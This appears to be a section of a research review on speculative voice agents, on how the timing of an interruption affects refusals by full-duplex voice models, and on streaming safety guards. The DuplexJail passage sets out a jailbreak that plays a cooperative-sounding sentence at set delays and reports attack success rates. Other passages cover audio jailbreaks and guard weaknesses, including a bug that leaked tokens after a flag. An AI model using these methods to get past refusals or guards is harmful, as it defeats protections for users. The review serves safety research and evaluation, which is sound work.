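The delays below come from different tests and are measured from different starting points, so they show the effect of each method but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Test | Delay without early work | Delay with early work | Early work that was wrong or unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative Interaction Agents | 500 requests to a simulated laptop assistant | 7.6 s | 4.4 s | No rate reported |
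| Heartbeat Thinking | 100 recordings of real speech | 8.1 s | 4.4 s | Wrong or outdated results used in 4% of answers |
| RASSG | 1,200 synthetic recordings with corrections | 8.7 s | 3.7 s | At least one irreversible wrong action in 3.15% of runs |
| On-device method | Synthetic requests on a Samsung phone | 5.8 s (median) | 4.6 s (median) | All 21 early searches wasted in a separate test with changed requests |
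| Voice-Light | 13 turns by one person | 1.5 s (median of 4 turns) | 0.7 s (median of 9 turns) | No early reply used in 4 of 13 turns |

The figures for Speculative Interaction Agents come from OpenAI's voice interface, where accuracy fell slightly, from 54.9% to 53.2%. Hooper and colleagues also trained two small models to act before the speaker finished, which made them 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast on tidy requests. They then tested the models on 177 requests that people had actually spoken, some of which included changes of mind. When the models waited for the whole request, their accuracy was already low, at 22.0% and 19.2%. Acting early reduced it to 13.6% and 15.3% respectively, and also made both models slower, because they got stuck repeating actions. The speed gains on tidy requests are therefore poor evidence of how such small models would handle the example about Anna.

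On average, Heartbeat Thinking made its first correct call 4.4 seconds before the user stopped speaking. It completed 65% of the tasks, compared with 63% to 75% for three systems that waited. In 70.6% of recordings where users changed their minds, it issued a corrected call before they had finished. The answer could still be wrong after a correct call, as with the coffee maker, so testing only the calls would miss some failures.

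RASSG made irreversible mistakes far less often than a controller that acts when two transcripts agree, which made them in 50% of runs. Without active cancellation, RASSG's rate rose to 49.92%, so cancellation accounts for nearly all the improvement over starting at the same moment and letting the action run. Waiting for the speaker to finish led to irreversible mistakes in only 0.58% of runs. RASSG saved five seconds compared with waiting, but made about five times as many of these mistakes.

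On Lin and colleagues' recordings of real speech, RASSG made irreversible mistakes in 57% of runs, and even waiting for the speaker to finish led to them in 40%. Most of RASSG's mistakes occurred because the software misunderstood the complete request, which no cancellation rule can fix. Among requests that the software eventually understood, RASSG's rate was 32.14%, compared with 50% for acting on two matching transcripts. The 3.15% rate on synthetic speech is therefore weak evidence of how often a real product would make such mistakes.

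The phone system wasted only 5 searches in its main test, but 21 in a set of 24 requests with corrections, retractions, late requests or changes of topic. Early searching alone didn't shorten the median delay. The median delay fell when the software also added the results to the language model's input and reused them if the model issued the same search again.

Voice-Light's figures are the weakest evidence that starting early saves time. Its 36 measured turns had a median delay of 758 milliseconds, but they all came from one person, and only 13 had a full record of the early work. Braun warns that the turns in which the early reply was kept may simply have been easier.

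### Speed, accuracy or harm?

RASSG is the only one of the five whose main measure counts wrong actions that can no longer be cancelled, but its tools are simulated, with fixed running times and cancellation windows. The measure also weights all these mistakes equally, so sending 500 to the wrong person would count the same as booking a meeting at the wrong hour.

Hooper and colleagues measure harm indirectly. For the laptop assistant, they compare the final state of the simulated computer with the state that the correct actions would have produced. A message sent to the wrong person and a message never sent would both count as failures in the accuracy score, although the first is usually worse.

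The evaluation of Heartbeat Thinking mainly covers speed, reuse of early results and task success. Its success rule penalises wrong or extra calls by the model that writes the answer, but does not similarly penalise extra calls made during speech. An assistant could therefore change something by mistake while the user is still speaking, complete the task later and still pass. The 4% figure counts answers based on bad results, not harmful changes. Zhang and colleagues found the cart error by examining individual failures.

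Jung and colleagues measure delay, tool choice and wasted searches. Only tools that read data run early, so a wrong guess can't alter the user's data. However, the researchers don't measure what unnecessary searches reveal to the search service. Braun's live sessions measure only delay. The separate test of pauses counts how often the detector would cut a speaker off, but doesn't examine what the assistant would do next.

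A test of harm would have to record whether an early action ran, what it changed and whether anyone could reverse it. Xu and colleagues add that it should check whether the speaker had permission to request the action. They found no evaluation of spoken requests that combined refused, outdated, unclear and withdrawn permissions. They also note that a correct final state in a simulator doesn't show that the assistant is reliable with a live service.

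## Does the timing of speech change whether a voice model refuses?

In some open models, the timing of speech affects refusals, though less than the choice of words does. Two related models complied with harmful requests more often when the user added a certain sentence one second after the request than when the user said it after the model's reply. The difference was about 10 percentage points on one set of requests, but it reversed on another. OpenAI and Thinking Machines both announced voice models in 2026 that listen while they speak, but neither has reported a safety test that varies this timing.

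### Why playing one request and waiting isn't enough

Older voice models take turns, so they hear a whole request and then speak. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. In the design that Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes, the model alternates between taking in 200 milliseconds of input and producing 200 milliseconds of output. If $u_i$ is what the user says in slice $i$ and $y_i$ is what the model says, the model draws each slice of its speech from

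$$\Pr(y_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_i,\;y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

Here the user's input keeps growing while the model answers, whereas the prompt in a text chat stays fixed. A test that plays a request and then waits sets every later $u_i$ to silence, so it measures whether the model refuses a user who says nothing more. A real user can object or repeat the request during any of the 50 slices in a ten-second refusal.

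Thinking Machines writes that real-time interaction "stresses safety differently" than turn-based interaction does. But the refusal rates it reports come from typed requests with complete turns. Its own model and several from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team refused between 98% and 100% of these requests.

Two benchmarks include interruptions. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) played ten harmful requests in a row to Moshi, an open full-duplex model. Moshi refused 91.0% of them when the user waited for each reply to end and 90.7% when the user kept interrupting. Each interruption was another harmful request, so the test shows that Moshi keeps refusing when interrupted, but not whether it does so when a user challenges the refusal.

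In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, Lin, Kuan and colleagues (2025) had an automated examiner hold live conversations with voice models, either waiting its turn or sometimes interrupting. On a five-point safety scale, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored 4.53 when the examiner waited its turn and 4.44 when it sometimes interrupted. Freeze-Omni, an open model, dropped from 4.27 to 3.94, while Moshi rose from 3.51 to 3.67. The examiner adapts its words to the conversation, so these differences could come from what it said as well as when it spoke.

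Sometimes the model should interrupt the user. *DuplexAct* (2026) tests whether a model does so when a user describes doing something dangerous. The interruption counts only if it addresses the danger, so "sorry to interrupt" alone isn't enough.

### The same sentence at different moments

In *DuplexJail*, Roh, Chandran and colleagues (2026) separated timing from wording by keeping the added words fixed and changing only when the model heard them. They used a speech synthesiser to read aloud 720 harmful requests, 520 from the AdvBench collection and 200 from HarmBench. They then played a recorded sentence that sounds like the start of a cooperative answer. The idea comes from prefill, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's own answer, but here the sentence arrives as the user's speech.

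The recording started at one of these moments:

- as soon as the request ended
- half a second or one second later
- when a refusal phrase appeared in the text the model produces alongside its speech
- after the model's first reply, once it had been silent for 0.9 seconds

An automated judge classified each response as harmful or not from its full transcript. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over three runs, for the sentence that worked best in an initial screening.

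| Model | Requests | No added sentence | At request end | After 0.5 s | After 1 s | On refusal | After the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | AdvBench | 6.5% | 29.3% | 38.2% | 40.3% | 35.6% | 31.2% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | AdvBench | 9.4% | 39.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% | 48.6% | 37.9% |
| FLM-Audio | AdvBench | 19.3% | 15.1% | 13.3% | 18.6% | 18.7% | 20.2% |
| BayLing-Duplex | AdvBench | 41.2% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 15.3% | Not tested | 40.3% |
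| PersonaPlex | HarmBench | 11.0% | 19.5% | 25.7% | 20.5% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| PersonaPlex-RL | HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio | HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex | HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | 8.8% | Not tested | 25.7% |

On AdvBench, interrupting with the sentence at one second raised the rate by 33.8 points for PersonaPlex and 39.3 points for PersonaPlex-RL. An ordinary follow-up after the reply raised it by 24.7 and 28.5 points. Nearly three-quarters of the effect therefore occurs without an interruption, and timing accounts for the remaining 9.1 and 10.8 points.

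On HarmBench, the largest rises at a fixed delay were 14.7 and 12.3 points, both at half a second. At one second, the sentence did slightly worse than after the reply. HarmBench is probably the fairer test of timing, because Roh and colleagues chose the sentence that worked best on PersonaPlex with AdvBench requests when played straight after a refusal, which favours speaking mid-answer on AdvBench.

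The screening also shows that wording matters a lot. Roh and colleagues list eight phrases played to PersonaPlex at the moment of refusal. Attack success rates ranged from 0.0% to 37.9%, and four phrases lowered the rate below the model's 6.2% baseline. By comparison, PersonaPlex's AdvBench rate varied only from 29.3% to 40.3% when the strongest phrase was played at each of the five moments. Each phrase had only one screening run, but differences this large between phrases are unlikely to be due to chance.

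FLM-Audio showed the clearest timing effect, with a different added sentence. Adding that sentence at half a second raised the attack success rate from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. Adding it at one second did not raise the rates, which were 17.3% and 5.5%. Recordings without the added sentence suggest that FLM-Audio has started speaking by half a second in only 5.4% of trials and by one second in 78.8%. The model may therefore have taken the sentence as part of the request when it came at half a second. If so, a test that only interrupts models while they are speaking would miss the moment when FLM-Audio is most vulnerable.

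Whether the model is already talking can't be the whole explanation, though. Two seconds after the request, all four models would normally be speaking in almost every trial, yet the strongest sentence still worked far better on the PersonaPlex models than on the other two. Across delays of up to ten seconds, its effect on the PersonaPlex models peaked at about one second and stayed above the baseline throughout.

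### Did BayLing-Duplex become safer?

BayLing-Duplex's success rate on AdvBench fell from 41.2% to 15.3% when the sentence came at one second. Roh and colleagues warn that the interruption may have silenced the model or cut its answer short. The other timings fit that explanation, because the rate was near its baseline when the sentence came ten seconds after the request or after the reply. A model that stops talking whenever someone interrupts will produce less harmful speech, but also less that is useful, and the success rate counts this the same as a refusal.

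The measure is similarly limited for the other models, because it records whether the response was harmful, not whether the model began to refuse and then complied. In the tests that waited for a refusal, the sentence played in about 84% of AdvBench trials and 59% of HarmBench trials for the two PersonaPlex models. Roh and colleagues also scored the trials in which it didn't play, so the "on refusal" column isn't the share of refusals that the sentence overturned.

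The models also ran under different conditions, so it makes sense to compare each model with its own baseline but not to rank the four by safety. Both PersonaPlex models had an instruction to refuse harmful requests, while FLM-Audio's released interface doesn't accept such instructions and BayLing-Duplex malfunctioned when given one.

### What did the user actually hear?

A voice service can generate speech much faster than a phone or browser plays it. When a user interrupts, the model may already have several sentences in its context that the user hasn't heard. *PACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers a 10 am booking and then generates a change to 2 pm. A user who says "OK" after hearing only the first offer could end up with the 2 pm booking.

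Their system, PACE, keeps track of how much of the answer has been played. The browser sends its playback position along with each piece of microphone audio. When the user interrupts, the server takes these steps:

1. It notes the playback position at the moment the user began to speak.
2. It holds back the user's new speech, stops the model and discards any audio that hasn't been played.
3. It feeds the model up to the last five seconds of played audio, followed by a recorded phrase saying that this is what the user heard.
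4. It releases the user's new speech to the model.

The researchers tested this on 108 interruptions of spoken lists, where the user asked the assistant to repeat the current item, say more about it or go on to the next. Only cancelling the answer led to the right item in 25.0% of cases, and PACE raised this to 96.3%. For requests to say more, it rose from 2.8% to 94.4%. Results for "next" are less reliable because the judge couldn't see the unheard items. PACE delayed the response after an interruption by about 59 milliseconds.

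This test covered one model on lists, used an automated judge, and didn't measure safety. The playback position also shows only what the user could have heard, not whether they were listening. But the same gap between what a model generates and what the user hears affects any safety score for speech. Suppose an assistant generates 20 seconds of speech that turns harmful at the 12th second, and the user interrupts at the 8th. The generated answer is unsafe, but the user heard nothing harmful. An answer can also be safe as a whole but leave the user with a dangerous mistake, if they interrupt before the assistant corrects it.

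Evaluators should state whether they score the speech a model generates or the speech played to the user, because the first is better evidence about the model and the second is better evidence about what reached the user. DuplexJail scores recordings of the model's speech and doesn't measure playback on a user's device.

The difference can also affect what the model does next. Suppose a model has generated a complete refusal, but the user interrupts after hearing two words. The model then continues from a firm refusal if the whole response stays in the context, or from a fragment if the software removes the unheard part. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's Realtime API lets developers remove unheard speech, whereas Google's Gemini Live keeps whatever it has already sent to the user's device. The same interruption could leave the two products with different contexts. It is unknown whether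 this changes how often they refuse, and neither PACE nor DuplexJail tested it.

### How far do the results carry to commercial products?

Most studies of audio jailbreaks change how a request sounds or what it says, then wait for the answer. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests. Plain speech worked 7.1% of the time on average. When each request was tried in many versions, with different accents, emotions and languages, at least one version worked 45.8% of the time. Rewriting the request as part of a story, without changing the voice, worked 37.6% of the time. Timing is therefore one weakness among several, and current evidence doesn't show that it is the largest.

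Instructing the models to be careful cut the attacks' average success rate from 24.5% to 6.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%.

Commercial models have usually resisted plain harmful speech better than open ones. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) asked each of 350 harmful questions five times. On average, four open models gave at least one harmful answer to 69.14% of the questions, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro did so for 1.81%. But an attack designed for speech succeeded on 70.67% of a different set of requests to Gemini. A near-perfect score on plain requests is therefore weak evidence that a product would resist a well-timed interruption.

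Open and commercial models can also fail for different reasons. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) checks both whether a model understood the danger in a spoken request and whether it refused. No open model understood more than about half of the requests. Gemini-3-flash-preview understood 70.7% but still answered half. An open model may therefore look safe because it didn't follow the conversation, and a more capable model could respond differently to the same interruption.

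The PersonaPlex results are the hardest to generalize. Thinking Machines describes PersonaPlex as a smaller model built for speed rather than intelligence, and Roh and colleagues tested it without a separate guard. GPT-Live-1, the full-duplex model that OpenAI released in July 2026 for ChatGPT's voice mode, has more protection. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the service checks both sides of the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the model or end the call. The model can also pass harder tasks to OpenAI's text models, which have their own safety training.

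On difficult recordings of real users asking for help with illicit activity, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.74 for the older voice model. OpenAI picked cases that the older models handled poorly, so the comparison favours the new one. The tests score the response to a given recording and don't vary when the user interrupts.

Outside researchers could test the effect of timing on a commercial product. They would need only a loudspeaker and a clock to play a sentence one second after a request. Roh and colleagues instead waited for a refusal phrase, which requires access to the model's text as it is generated. A test on a commercial product would measure its safeguards along with the model, so a low attack success rate wouldn't show that the model itself had kept refusing.

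## How does a guard judge an answer that is still being written?

A streaming guard scores each new prefix of the answer and stops the answer when the scores meet some rule, such as two high scores in a row. Some guards estimate whether the text so far is already unsafe, while others estimate how likely the answer is to end up unsafe. In published tests, guards trained on prefixes usually come within a few points of guards that read the finished answer. A guard trained only on finished answers does much worse on fragments, largely because it flags many safe ones.

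### What goes wrong when a finished-answer guard reads fragments

Li and colleagues measured this mismatch alongside their own streaming guard, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM). They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes to classify complete answers as harmful or harmless, then ran the same models on each growing prefix. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers.

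| Model size (parameters) | Finished-answer guard on complete answers | Same guard on growing prefixes | SCM on growing prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest guard wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it saw them complete and 36.8% when it saw only prefixes. It also caught more of the harmful answers from prefixes (98.4%, up from 92.3%), so its problem with prefixes was flagging too much. A likely reason is that a half-written warning can look like an instruction before the words that make it a warning arrive.

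Checking every prefix also gives a guard more chances to raise a false flag, but that can't be the main cause, because SCM makes just as many checks and its largest version wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers. The 14-point drop at the largest size may still exaggerate the problem, because that guard was already worse on complete answers than the two smaller ones, which lost 7 and 10 points.

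Reusing a guard built for finished answers is also slow. If it rereads the whole answer after every 32 new tokens, it processes about 6,100 tokens for a 600-token answer. A guard built for streaming keeps its earlier computations and processes each of the 600 tokens once.

### Boundary detection

Boundary detection asks whether the prefix is already unsafe. If the onset is at token $s$, the correct label for the prefix that ends at token $t$ is

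$$b_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } t<s,\\ 1 & \text{if } t\ge s.\end{cases}$$

The label can change from safe to unsafe once and never changes back.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, learns labels of this kind. It is a Qwen3 language model with small classifiers attached to its last layer. One classifier rates the user's prompt, and another rates the answer after every token. The possible ratings are safe, unsafe and controversial, which covers content that some products would allow and others wouldn't. If $p_t$ is the probability that the guard gives to the correct rating at token $t$, training minimises

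$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,$$

along with a similar term for the type of harm.

This training needs an onset for every unsafe answer. The Qwen team had several models continue each prefix and set the onset at the first token that passed two checks. At least 85% of the continuations had to be unsafe or controversial, and a large model given only the prefix had to classify it as already unsafe. The large model's check makes this boundary detection, because it should reject a prefix like "To build a bomb, first you must", however harmful the continuations are.

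On seven sets of English answers, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the version that reads finished answers. Both averages slightly overstate performance because they use whichever treatment of controversial content scored better on each set. The streaming version lost the most on SafeRLHF, at nearly six points, and XSTest, at nearly five. Many of XSTest's harmless answers sound dangerous, so a guard may need to read the rest of the answer to distinguish them from harmful ones.

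Reasoning text is harder to judge than ordinary answers because it is informal and wanders. When the test included a model's reasoning as well as its answer, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

### Forecasting

A boundary detector that works as intended waits for unsafe text to appear. A forecaster can act earlier, because it estimates how harmful the finished answer is likely to be. Kavumba and colleagues define the correct score for their guard, StreamGuard, as

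$$V(x,y_{\le t})=\mathbb{E}\big[\,O(x,\;y_{\le t},\;\tilde y_{>t})\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, $\tilde y_{>t}$ is a possible continuation, and $O$ is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The expectation averages over possible continuations, weighted by how likely each one is.

Nobody can list every continuation, so they sampled 16 for each training prefix, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models, and averaged the judge's scores:

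$$\hat v_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16}O\big(x,\;y_{\le t},\;\tilde y^{(m)}_{>t}\big).$$

If the judge scores 12 of the continuations as 1 and the other four as 0, the guard learns to score that prefix at 0.75, though the correct boundary label for the same prefix might be 0. Sampling happens only in training. In use, StreamGuard scores the prefix directly.

The target depends partly on which model writes the continuations. The resulting guard stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers on time when Llama 3 8B wrote all of them, but only 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. Continuations from the model being guarded would be the most relevant, but StreamGuard is meant to work with any model, so Kavumba and colleagues used a mixture of models.

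Using the highest score instead of the average makes the guard respond to the worst likely outcome. This raised on-time stops from 92.6% to 95.1%, but also raised the false alarm rate on harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### Does forecasting beat boundary detection?

Of the 813 unsafe answers in the Qwen team's timing test, the largest StreamGuard stopped 92.6% on time, compared with 89.9% for the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream, a difference of about 22 answers. StreamGuard missed 4.9% (about 40 answers), and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9% (about 64). Their false alarm rates on a separate set of harmless answers were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%.

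This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forecasting, because one guard started from a Llama model and the other from a Qwen model. A fairer comparison is between two guards with 0.6 billion parameters that both started from Qwen3. The forecaster stopped 92.3% on time and missed 4.7%, while the boundary detector stopped 88.3% on time and missed 9.6%. False alarms were again nearly equal, at 7.2% and 7.1%. The training data still differed, but this is reasonable evidence that forecasting helps.

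This result is much weaker evidence that forecasting stops answers before anything unsafe appears. In 91% of the test answers, the first sentence is already unsafe. A stop counts as on time if it comes before the first unsafe sentence ends, so "on time" usually means only that the guard flagged an unsafe answer within one sentence. Answers that turn harmful later, such as in the fifth paragraph, would test forecasting better.

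### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

A forecast made now should equal the average of the forecasts that the guard will make one token later:

$$V_t=\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{\le t}\big].$$

Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, use this property to train classifiers that read a text piece by piece. Suppose an answer has reached "To build a bomb, first you must". There is a 70% chance that the next word leads towards instructions, after which the risk is 0.9, and a 30% chance that it leads towards a refusal, after which the risk is 0.1. The risk now is

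$$0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1=0.66.$$

A guard is inconsistent if it scores a prefix 0.30 when its next scores will average 0.66 across the possible continuations. The score can still jump up or down in any one answer as new words arrive, but if a guard's scores tend to rise by a predictable amount, it could have raised them earlier.

The usual way to train such a classifier is to compare the score at every prefix with the final label $y$. If $H(a,b)$ is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predicting $b$ when the target is $a$, direct training minimises

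$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(y,\,p_t).$$

Maystre and colleagues use the final label only at the last token. Everywhere else, the target is the classifier's own prediction one token later, taken from the previous round of training:

$$H(y,\,p_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}H(p'_{t+1},\,p_t).$$

This lets the classifier learn from texts that are similar for a while and then diverge. In a simple artificial process with $W$ possible states at each step, the squared error of the early predictions provably becomes $W$ times smaller than with direct training as the amount of data grows. The proof doesn't cover language models, but on ordinary text classification the gain was comparable to using a base model ten times as large.

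The method was tested on text classification and on checking answers to school mathematics problems, not on safety. It is attractive for guards because its training needs no extra text, whereas StreamGuard's needs 16 new continuations for each prefix. But its early targets come from the classifier's own predictions, which may be wrong.

The consistency equation applies only to forecasts. A boundary label can rise from 0 to 1 but never fall, which is correct for a guard that reports whether something unsafe has appeared. A forecast that can never fall satisfies the equation only if it stays constant.

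### Learning from labels on whole answers

Most safety datasets label only the complete answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained Anthropic's streaming guard on such labels by applying each one to every prefix of its answer. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, the training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(y,\,p_t),$$

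where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}$ is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token. It keeps the guard close to a normal language model.

These labels are often wrong about the earliest prefixes, but they make more sense for training a guard to forecast whether the full answer will be harmful. If ten harmful and ten harmless training answers share an opening, the score that minimises the penalty on that opening is 0.5, the share that turned out harmful. The method therefore resembles StreamGuard's, except that it uses only the one continuation in each training answer.

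Harmful answers are far more common in training data than in a product. If only one answer in 1,000 with that opening turns out harmful in use, a forecast of 0.5 is far too high.

#### The cumulative maximum

Sharma and colleagues also wanted training to reflect the fact that a guard can't take back a stop. They therefore replaced the current score with the highest score so far. If $\sigma(z_t)$ is the guard's score at token $t$, its prediction during training is

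$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau).$$

Suppose the first three tokens of a harmless answer score 0.20, 0.72 and 0.40. With the cumulative maximum, the prediction at the third token is still 0.72, so training penalises the spike again there and at every later token until a higher score replaces it. This is appropriate because a single spike could have stopped the answer.

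However, only the token with the highest score receives a correction, which can make training unstable. The weight $\omega$ therefore starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Sharma and colleagues report that using the maximum improved performance.

#### Giving most weight to the highest scores

The cumulative maximum doesn't solve the problem of a harmless opening shared by harmful and harmless answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the next version of Anthropic's system, address it by changing how much each token counts. They average the guard's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the penalty at each token by

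$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{\bar z_j/\tau}}.$$

In the experiments, $\tau$ is 1. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and negative scores mean harm is unlikely.

Suppose an answer has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points, with weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the answer is harmful, the total penalty is 0.06, because the low scores on the opening hardly count. With equal weights it would be 2.7, and training would push the guard to score the harmless opening as dangerous. If the answer is harmless, the high score at the end gets nearly all the weight, and the penalty is 3.0, compared with 1.0 with equal weights. The guard can therefore give an opening a low score with little penalty, but a confident false alarm is penalized heavily.

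In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break Anthropic's safeguards, averaging and weighting each lowered the attack success rate, and using both lowered it most. The tests count an attack as blocked if the guard flags it at any point, even at the last token, so they give evidence of the method's accuracy but little evidence of how early the guard stops an answer.

#### Linking the token scores to the verdict

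SCM learns from labels on individual words as well as on whole answers. During training, it produces a score for each token and a score $c$ for the whole answer. If $m$ is the highest token score, an extra term penalises disagreement between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logic}}=-\log(1-c+cm).$$

This term is based on the rule that a harmful answer must contain at least one harmful token. If the whole-answer score is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If the highest token score is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. Li and colleagues also want harmless answers to contain no harmful tokens, but the model has to learn that almost entirely from the word labels. With a whole-answer score of 0.1 and a token score of 0.9, this term adds a penalty of only 0.01.

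The results fit this interpretation at two of the three model sizes. In the largest SCM, adding the term raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4% to 97.2% and false alarms from 0.7% to 2.3%. In the middle-sized model, it improved both measures.

All three versions of SCM reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing, on average, the first 18% of the tokens in a harmful answer. Harmful answers in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words. SCM stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%.

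These are good results, but the test answers came from the same collection as the training answers. The 18% figure also doesn't show whether SCM stopped answers before or after they became unsafe. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping points in 300 answers with the points where human reviewers marked the start of unsafe content. SCM and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to stop answers before that point. Fang and colleagues attribute this to overreaction to individual words, but the guards may instead have correctly predicted what was coming. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the guards on harmless answers with similar openings.

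#### Letting the guard refine its own labels

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, start with whole-answer labels and gradually replace them with estimates of where the risk rises. After each pass through the training data, the software looks at how the guard's score changed over each harmful answer. It calculates $c_t$, the share of the total rise that had happened by token $t$, and sets the next target to

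$$q_t=\beta+(1-\beta)\,c_t.$$

Suppose the scores on a four-token harmful answer are 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Three-quarters of the rise happens at the third token, so $c_t$ is 0, 0, 0.75 and 1. When $\beta$ is 1, every token has a target of 1, as in ordinary training on whole-answer labels. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0.875 and 1. By the fourth pass $\beta$ is 0, and the first two tokens have a target of 0. Harmless answers keep a target of 0 throughout.

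On one dataset, this change cut false alarms from 137 to 38 but raised missed harmful answers from 10 to 31. The guard became less likely to stop an answer but more accurate overall, with F1 rising from 87.7 to 93.6. The method also depends on the guard's early predictions. If the score rises in the wrong place early in training, later targets may reinforce the mistake.

### From scores to a stop

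The same scores can stop an answer at different points under different rules. Suppose six tokens receive these scores, and a score of at least 0.70 counts as a hit:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Hit? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

- If one hit is enough, the guard stops the answer at token 2.
- If the rule needs two hits in a row, the guard stops at token 5. The hit at token 2 doesn't count because token 3 scored only 0.40.
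- If the rule needs four hits in total, the guard stops at token 6, after hits at tokens 2, 4, 5 and 6.

In their tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard needed two hits in a row to flag an answer. SCM counts all the hits in an answer, consecutive or not, and the operator chooses how many are needed for a flag. As that number rose from 1 to 10, the precision of SCM's flags rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Li and colleagues suggest a low number for a children's product and a higher one for customer service, where interruptions are more annoying than dangerous.

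Stopping an answer after a fixed total number of hits causes more false stops in long answers, because old hits never expire. Suppose a guard gives a false hit on one safe token in 200, independently of the others. In a safe answer of 600 tokens, the chance of a false stop is about 95% if the guard stops at the first hit, 35% if it stops at four in total and 1.5% if it stops at two in a row. In a safe answer of 1,200 tokens, the chance rises to about 85% for four in total but only 3% for two in a row. Real false hits cluster around alarming words, so the two-in-a-row rule would cause more false stops than this, but scattered hits in a long answer would still add up under a total count.

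Anthropic's newer guard keeps a running average of token scores that gives recent tokens more weight. A single high score barely changes the average, but a steady run of them raises it. This means the guard reacts with some delay when an answer suddenly turns harmful.

A correct decision also has to reach the software that delivers the text. Anthropic offered to pay outside testers for finding general ways around its first system. One report appeared to describe such a method, but Sharma and colleagues found that the guard had flagged the content and a bug had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

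#### Asking for a second opinion

Another way to reduce false alarms is to examine a flagged prefix more closely before stopping the answer. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "how to overdose" in a discussion of overdose prevention. Its system, built on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream, runs a second check whenever it flags a token. This check predicts a summary of the rest of the answer, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe.

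With GPT-4o as the protected model, needless refusals fell from 28.4% to 7.2% on average across four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, and the attack success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. Without the second check, needless refusals were 28.7% and the attack success rate was 12.0%. The second check therefore removed most of the needless refusals but let through slightly more attacks, while the rest of the system produced the drop in attack success. The second check can't catch anything the first check misses, because it runs only after the first check raises a flag.

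The lower attack success rate came from further training of the first check. Wang and colleagues combine $g_s$, the update that improves token-by-token safety detection, with the part of the reasoning update that points in the same direction. But that part is just a multiple $c$ of $g_s$, so the combined update is

$$g_s+\lambda c\,g_s=(1+\lambda c)\,g_s.$$

As written, the reasoning examples change the size of each step but not its direction, so the improvement may come mainly from extra training on token labels rather than from what the guard learned about reasoning.

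The second check runs while the model continues to write, so the model does not pause after every suspicious token. However, if a product shows text immediately, the user may see more unsafe text before the second check finishes.

### Should a guard read text or the model's activations?

SCM, Qwen3Guard-Stream and StreamGuard read text, so they can protect a model whose internals are secret. Other guards read the protected model's activations, so they need access to its internals, but they can reuse computation the model has already done.

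Anthropic's newer guard is partly a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate text guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

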